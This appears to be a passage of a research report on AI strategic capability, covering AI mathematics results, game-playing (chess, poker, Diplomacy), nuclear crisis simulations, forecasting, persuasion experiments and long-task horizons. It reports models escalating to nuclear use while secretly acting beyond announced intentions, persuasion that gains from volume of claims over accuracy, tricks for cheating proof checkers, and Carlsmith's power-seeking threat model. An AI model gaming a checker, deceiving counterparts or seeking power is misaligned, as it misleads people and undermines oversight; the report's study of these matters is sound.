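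Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It worked without human help or internet access, but it could run programs and read 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but the attempt cost $405, so it did not count.

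Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all the attempts, it resolved five conjectures:

| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 to $1,384 |
| Networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
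| Prime factors of sums of two numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees contained in networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates of networks that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All this cost more than $220,000, and 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures produced nothing. Even so, the results are impressive. The first conjecture in the table, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second set has a smaller largest member. Erdős thought that the largest member of any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for large enough n, the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

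Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single set of mathematical papers that OpenAI released that month.

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts written largely by an unnamed model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the significant results into 372 families. The company did not publish its prompts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts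 the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve as well.

Two later results concerned problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the equations behind much of particle physics. On 10 November five physicists invited by OpenAI confirmed that the model's Lean proof matched that part of the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz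 Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the main ideas were already in the written record, and the model did more of the difficult work than any group of people had.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs accepted every step.

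According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which, he said, Claude "far outpaced me". People may have been close to a proof without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shown colleagues parts of his own proof, a 900-page draft that mathematicians are still checking.

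Lean can establish that a proof is correct before anyone understands it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes both his successful check of the code and a 265-page guide for human readers, which relies on thirteen claims it does not prove. A training reward requires only a correct verdict, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere has to understand them.

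These models now solve some problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. By the strict standard, that makes them superhuman on those problems, though not yet at mathematics as a whole. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems but not to find good ones, which is often the harder part of research. The companies also disclose too little to determine how much each kind of training contributed. Still, the results rule out an imitation ceiling on the combined method in mathematics.

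### Where outcomes are slow, rare or disputed

A strong checker has to reject cheating as well as recognise success. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, a submission could cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by adding the conclusion as an assumption. Their checking program compares every definition with a trusted copy and rejects extra axioms. Training needs similar protection because it reinforces anything that earns the reward, including tricks.

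Diplomacy and war have no comparable checker. A treaty may take twenty years to succeed or fail, and thousands of decisions by other people will affect the result. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether a policy worked. If no attack follows a threat, the threat may have deterred one, or the other side may never have planned one. Historians still disagree about whether the Munich agreement of 1938 helped Britain by giving it time to rearm or helped Germany more, and a reward based on either view would teach a model that view.

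Learning from outcomes also requires many cases. Suppose one negotiating strategy works 55% of the time and another 50%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,600 trials of each by the usual statistical standards. A computer can check that many attempted proofs quickly, but states do not face thousands of similar crises, and nobody would accept the failures such training requires.

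Human judgement can be used when an outcome can't be checked. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained several base models on mathematics, conversation or mixtures of the two. Adding conversations to the mathematics, with a reward model scoring both, kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the available gains on open-ended tasks, so mathematics alone evidently had not supplied them all. However, a reward model scores how good an answer seems, which for a campaign plan may be very different from whether it would work.

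Simulation produces outcomes faster and less expensively than the real world does. It works well where people know the rules, as in the flight of a missile or the movement of supplies along a railway, and a strategist could learn many useful skills this way. But training will also favor plans that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the simulator scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The plan with the highest score will look about 32 points better than it is. Searching through more plans increases this overestimate unless the simulator also improves.

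Self-play gives the learner an opponent that improves as it does. In a game between two players with opposed interests, an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Self-play can approach such a strategy without human examples, but it does not always do so. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program much stronger than any professional by using a tactic that the program had rarely faced in its own games. Where success depends on cooperation, as in the board game Diplomacy, a system that practises only with copies of itself may adopt habits that human partners do not share.

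Neither method can supply facts about real opponents that the designers left out. In 2002 the American armed forces held a large war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired general who commanded the opposing side, sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance and sank much of the American fleet with a surprise missile attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. A model trained on the game after these changes would have learned that the original American plan worked.

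## What strategic capability is, and how language models play games of strategy

Van Riper's surprise attack in Millennium Challenge took several skills. He had to guess what the American fleet would do, work out what its commanders expected of him, and hide his preparations until he was ready to strike. Strategic capability, the skill of choosing actions that achieve distant goals against uncertainty and against others who plan and adapt, is a bundle of abilities like these:

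- Forecasting is estimating how likely events are, including the effects of one's own actions.
- Modelling others means working out what they know, what they want and what they expect.
- Long-term planning is choosing actions now for the sake of results much later.
- Influence covers persuading, bargaining, threatening and deceiving.
- Gathering resources means building up money, allies, information or anything else that widens later choices.
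- Revising plans means noticing that a plan is failing and changing it in time.

People can be very good at some of these and poor at others. A person can become a chess champion without being good at winning allies, and a party leader may win elections without thinking ten moves ahead.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "strategizing" as one of six superpowers an AI system might have. He meant planning, forecasting and setting priorities well enough to achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition. He put persuading people and making money under other superpowers, so his term is narrower than the bundle above.

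Bostrom was describing a level of skill. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also considers whether a system uses its skill to pursue objectives. He is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They do agentic planning, meaning they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning this model covers what would happen if they gained or lost power over people.

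AlphaZero meets the condition for agentic planning, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the game it is playing. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't necessarily planning in Carlsmith's sense, since it may never use the plan to choose its own actions. A system has strategic awareness if it can judge, about as well as a person could, what more computing power would let it do, and if it uses that judgement in its plans.

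The business plan also illustrates the difference between knowing about strategy and performing it. Chess manuals, generals' memoirs and bargaining textbooks describe strategy at length, and a model can learn to explain all of it. Performing well means repeatedly choosing good actions in a particular situation while someone else tries to make them fail. Games test performance directly because they have winners.

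### Chess and poker

Chess tests planning against an opponent when both sides can see everything. In August 2025 Google's data science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena, where general language models play one another. Eight leading models took part in the opening chess exhibition, and according to Chessdom, a chess news site, OpenAI's o3 won. The models received the game as text and had no tools and no list of legal moves. Each pair also played more than 40 matches for a ranking similar to the Elo scale. On that scale, the expected score of player A against player B is

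E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%. Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Games among language models therefore cannot reveal how the best of them compares with people.

Comparing language models with people requires an opponent of known human strength. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues used Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateurs rated around 1100. They tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, and some lost to a player that chose its moves at random. By contrast, the small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained only on game records played at around 1500, though ratings from different tests are only roughly comparable.

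General models have probably been trained on more writing about chess than any person has read, and they have also been trained on outcomes and human ratings. Their poor results suggest that text about chess, even with general training in reasoning, was not enough for them to keep track of the pieces and calculate exactly. Models have improved since these tests. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's chess ranking in early 2026, but this ranking again compared language models only with one another.

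Specialised programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero are far stronger than both language models and human players. Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* (2025) that these two programs would beat every frontier model "without a doubt". Banning tools makes sense for measuring a language model's own play, but the results understate what the model could achieve in practice, because with access to a computer it could run Stockfish.

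In poker, players have to act without seeing each other's cards, and bluffing is a good example of the gap between knowledge and performance. Suppose the pot is P and a player bets B on the last round, either with the best hand or as a bluff. An opponent who calls wins P + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise. If q is the share of bets that are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good for the opponent when

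q (P + B) = (1 − q) B, so q = B / (P + 2B)

A poker player who bets the size of the pot should be bluffing one time in three. A model can state this rule and still bluff too rarely, or in a pattern that its opponent can learn.

Specialised programs are better than the best people at two-player poker. In 2017, one called Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, enough to separate skill from luck. Game Arena added a two-player poker tournament for general language models in 2026, but only models played, so the results don't show how they compare with professionals.

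Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* also describes adding Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly work against the rest and everyone debates whom to vote out. Google reports that models can detect when a player's public claims don't match their votes, and can use this to persuade teammates. Werewolf is closer to politics than chess is, because players have to persuade others as well as predict them.

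### Cicero's two halves

Diplomacy combines negotiation with a war game. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for supply centres on a map. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all give their orders at once. Players are free to break their promises, but it is very hard to advance without another player's help.

In 2022 Meta built a program called Cicero that played Diplomacy against people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main parts. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the messages, and a separate planner chose the moves. The language model had learned first from internet text, by restoring damaged passages instead of predicting the next token, and then from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 online games.

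The planner began with a model that imitated human players, taking into account the board and the conversation so far. It then adjusted its predictions on the assumption that players also tend to choose moves that benefit them. In simplified form, the probability it gave to an action a was

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where τ(a) is how often people would choose the action, Q(a) is its expected value to the player, and λ sets how much weight human habit gets. Suppose people choose the obvious move 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, and the better one is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the planner expects the better move 11% of the time. With λ at 0.02, it expects it 94% of the time.

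After predicting the other players' moves, the planner searched for the best response. It had learned to estimate which positions were good through self-play, in which a penalty kept its moves close to human ones. The language model then received the planned moves as an "intent" and wrote a message to match. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy to support the attack. Several filters removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

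The researchers entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league without telling its opponents that it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. This makes Cicero a strong player but not a superhuman one. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped to hide Cicero's mistakes.

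### What the planner added

Bakhtin and colleagues had experts judge messages written for 126 game situations by three versions of the language model.

| Information given to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and planned moves | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

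Perplexity is two to the power of the cross-entropy loss in bits, so a drop from 8.02 to 7.70 lowers the loss by only about 0.06 bits per token. Yet the share of high-quality messages nearly doubled. Most of the words in a message are easy to predict without knowing the sender's plan, but whether the message is useful depends on the few words that reflect that plan. Training on text prediction gives a model little reward for getting those few words right.

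These ratings concern single messages, so they do not show how many games Cicero would have won without its planner. The researchers thought it needed one because a model trained only on the messages would learn to imitate the players, not to outperform them. Imitating players' moves was also unreliable, because a model could pick up accidental links between what people said and what they did. The planner estimated how good moves were without relying on how often people made them.

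But self-play could not replace data from human games. An earlier program that was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several people. Cicero needed human games to learn what people would accept, and it needed its planner to work out which requests were worth making. Even with both, it considered only how its messages would affect moves in the current turn. It did not plan for how a kindness or a broken promise might change a relationship later in the game, which matters a great deal in real diplomacy.

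General language models can now play Diplomacy without a separate planner or special training in the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each tested model played France in 20 games, with copies of the small model Devstral-Small playing the other six powers. Larger models generally scored higher, and o3 and Kimi-K2 did best. Errors affected 6% to 14% of their orders. If a power has six units and each order has an independent 10% chance of an error, all six orders are correct only about 53% of the time, which is a serious weakness in a game that depends on coordinated attacks.

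o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without negotiation. In games with negotiation, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suggest that o3 played better when it had no agreements to keep. If so, skill at moving units and skill at dealing with other players are partly separate in these models, as they were by design in Cicero.

Beating six copies of a small model is much easier than doing well in a league of experienced people, so these results do not show that general models now play as well as Cicero. There seem to be no comparable tests of the leading models of 2026 against people. Those models have had far more outcome training and can compare moves in a chain of thought before choosing one, so they may do some of the planner's work themselves.

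### Games without instructions

Chess, poker and Diplomacy all have published rules, and much has been written about them. Outside games, people often have to work out how a situation works by acting in it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure this ability. Its turn-based grid games come with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

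According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games' designers used only basic knowledge that people share, such as an understanding of objects, and avoided resemblances to existing games. By their test, two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. People can solve every game, usually within a few minutes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with the provider's harness. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses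 the conversation when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the provider's harness than at the highest setting with the standard one, so memory made more difference than extra reasoning. OpenAI described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The 99.9% better shows what Astra can do with the memory it was designed to use, which it would have in most real work.

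With the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline was the median number of actions taken by members of the public who completed the level, so the result does not show that Astra is superhuman.

Astra's notes show some of how it succeeded. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation, somewhat like computer code. In a separate test that let it run programs, it wrote tools for individual games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. These programs are much closer to an explicit world model than the taxi networks' incoherent street maps.

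The games were new, so Astra could not have learned their rules from text. It could have learned general methods from text, such as how to write a search program. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their effects. The games also always respond to an action in the same way, and their guards do not adapt their tactics to the player.

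### Simulated crises

Crisis simulations again involve intelligent opponents, and add threats, deadlines and the danger of disaster. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) summarises an early experiment in which five language models acted as the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive and erratic model was the only one not trained on human ratings.

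That model was the closest of the five to one trained only on text, so its behaviour may reflect the written record. Historians and novelists write far more about crises that led to war than about those that ended without one. A model that continues a crisis in the most typical way might therefore start a war because wars make better stories, without judging that war would help its side.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all trained on much more than text prediction. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two sides were nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each side's model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an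 intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% of games |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% of games |

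At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises this rule, under which accidents could only make things worse.

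The models' play had some features of real strategy. When little was at stake, Claude usually did what it had announced, which built trust. Once a conflict became more serious, Claude often went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in the record of earlier turns but did not adapt.

Other games show that a model can have useful knowledge and still play badly. In one without a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness of the situation was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms", then carried on as before. In another, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude had made the most accurate forecasts of the three models in games without deadlines, but that helped little once GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour.

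Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. If deadlines made no difference, a split as uneven as Claude's or GPT-5.2's would still occur about 6% of the time. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused some of the change. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the findings had not been peer-reviewed.

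A more basic problem is what counted as winning. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap:

change in A's territory ≈ k (a_A − a_B)

where a_A and a_B are the two sides' levels of escalation and k is a positive number. Whatever B does, A gains more ground that turn by escalating further. There were costs, since fighting wore down both sides' forces and a mutual all-out attack ended the game. But a large enough lead in territory won the game, so a one-sided nuclear attack could count as a victory. A real leader who won a border dispute this way would hardly call it a success. The refusal to make concessions may therefore reflect the scoring as much as anything the models had learned about strategy.

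Other simulations have gone differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. At first the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The surprised researchers then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical weapons. A model's behaviour in one simulation may depend heavily on how the scenario is written.

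Researchers can also compare models with people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave models the same briefings and choices as the human participants in crisis exercises. An earlier study that Payne describes found models more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. These comparisons can reveal unusual behaviour, but they cannot identify superhuman strategy. A model that always agreed with the experts would be no better than they are, and when a model disagrees with them, nobody can run the crisis for real to find out who was right.

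### What winning a game shows

Failure in a game is often easier to interpret than success. A model that cannot keep track of 32 chess pieces, or that gets one order in ten wrong, would probably struggle to run a campaign without help. A model that wins has shown it can combine some strategic skills under that game's conditions, which are usually much easier than those in politics.

Feedback, for example, is easier to learn from in a game where a button always has the same effect, because one press is enough to find out what it does. In politics, the same action can succeed once and fail the next time, and there are seldom enough similar cases to tell whether it helped.

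Opponents are also easier to understand in games. A chess player knows the opponent wants to win, and a Diplomacy player knows there are six rivals and what each needs. In a real crisis, a leader may not know who is making the other side's decisions or what they would count as victory. Most opponents in these tests were other language models, which may share the same weaknesses. An approach that works against them may fail against people, as Meta found when self-play alone produced an agent that was a poor ally to people.

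Until recently, planning skill and broad knowledge were mostly found in different systems. AlphaZero plans extremely well but has no knowledge outside its game, while general language models have broad knowledge of the world but have played unevenly. Cicero combined the two because engineers built a planner for one particular game. Astra's programs for the maze suggest that a general model can now build its own simple planner for a new problem, which would make the combination far more widely useful.

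Such a planner still needs a description of what each side can do, and in politics nobody can write a complete one. Diplomacy's map shows Europe before the First World War, and its players can only move, hold, support or transport units. Real governments had other options. In April 1917, Germany let Vladimir Lenin cross the country by train on his way home to Russia. His party seized power that November, and Russia left the war the following March.

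## Forecasting, persuasion and long tasks outside games

Nobody can list every option open to a government, but researchers have measured some parts of strategic capability outside games by comparing AI systems with skilled people at forecasting, persuasion and long tasks. The leading systems in these tests have all had training well beyond text prediction, so the results provide little evidence about what a system can learn from text alone.

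### Forecasts against the best human forecasters

A common measure of a forecast is its Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a candidate an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the candidate loses. If 80% is the right probability, such forecasts average 0.16, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

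The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower scores are better). The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters still had a clear lead earlier in 2026 on questions taken from prediction markets. They scored 80.3% and the nearest AI system 75.8%, on a scale where 50% is no better than a coin flip and 100% is perfect.

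The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI systems had already caught up in May on the other kind of question, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices and armed conflict records.

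Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has several language models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes this as the usual approach, in which a program guides a leading general model through a long research process.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. The institute agrees that this estimate becomes less reliable with time and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

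ForecastBench also gives entrants the current market price, so an entrant can do well on market questions by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found no entrant that clearly beat the price it received, after correcting for the number of forecasters tested (527). Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their similar scores may therefore depend a good deal on information already in the price.

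Direct contests between people and bots avoid the problem of an old human baseline. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters for the platform Metaculus competed against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so the contest did not establish that either side was better or that they were equal. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

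An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The scoring may also have favoured bots, because it rewarded entrants for staying close to the right answer for longest, and bots can update their forecasts at any hour.

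### Rare events and the effects of a decision

These results do not establish that AI has an advantage on rare, high-stakes political events. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose a war has a 1% chance of breaking out, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 5%. The second forecaster's expected score is only 0.0016 worse. Reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 200 independent questions of the same kind, but the error could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to mobilise.

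Testing models on past crises would provide more cases, but a model's training data may include how they ended. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers that claimed to beat superforecasters used questions whose answers were already known. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, so forecasts over several years are another gap in the evidence. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still gives an edge over longer periods, though competent AI forecasters are too new for this to have been tested rigorously.

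A strategist also needs to know what will happen if it takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Governments often mobilise because war is already likely, so war may follow mobilisation more often than it follows inaction, even if mobilising sometimes deters an attack.

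Forecasting bots benefit from doing far more research than people can. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes the company's bot reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checking Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel plans. The essay grants that AI lacks tacit knowledge gained from living, but argues that human forecasters often use judgement because thorough research would take too long. That is a good reason to think text can replace some tacit judgement, though it applies less well to a secret decision or a new kind of crisis, where there may be little to read.

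### Persuading one listener

In persuasion, AI has a clearer lead over skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader without knowing which it was. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted these ratings on average, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much larger the AI systems' effect was.

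| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

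The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by giving information. The systems averaged 294 words per message and replied with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over champion debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

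Persuaders who made more factual claims had larger effects, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims. This suggests that AI won mainly because it could say more, and that it did not need an unusually deep understanding of its listeners. It also means that the AI's success is not evidence that its arguments were sound.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to donate to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. AI's effect was just over three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between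 the two effects is more certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

These results are superhuman in the sense that AI did better than any person tested, but only in short text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than their participants did. People might also be more persuasive in person, especially with someone who already trusts them.

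### Keeping an ally

Much of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

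A strategist who needs a lasting coalition has to keep its members' support after the conversation ends, while opponents try to win them over. Members may have to take risks, and they need reasons to believe the others will do the same. The policy experiments tested none of this, since participants talked to one persuader at a time and risked nothing by agreeing.

The alliance against Napoleon suggests that a coalition may need money, armies and believable promises as well as persuasive negotiators. Earlier coalitions had fallen apart when members made their own peace with France. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 soldiers in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain also promised its allies £5 million.

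An AI system could talk to thousands of people at once and follow up with each of them every week, which no diplomat can do. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the persuasive effect.

### The length of tasks that models can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how well they handle long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it should complete half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, so it measures difficulty and not how long the model works. METR mostly hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, then fits a curve that can be written as

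P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With b at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at two thirds of 8-hour tasks and one third of 32-hour tasks.

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The estimate had a wide confidence interval, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks that it often fails, and the existing set had too few long ones.

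METR published further results on abilities that matter for AI research in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

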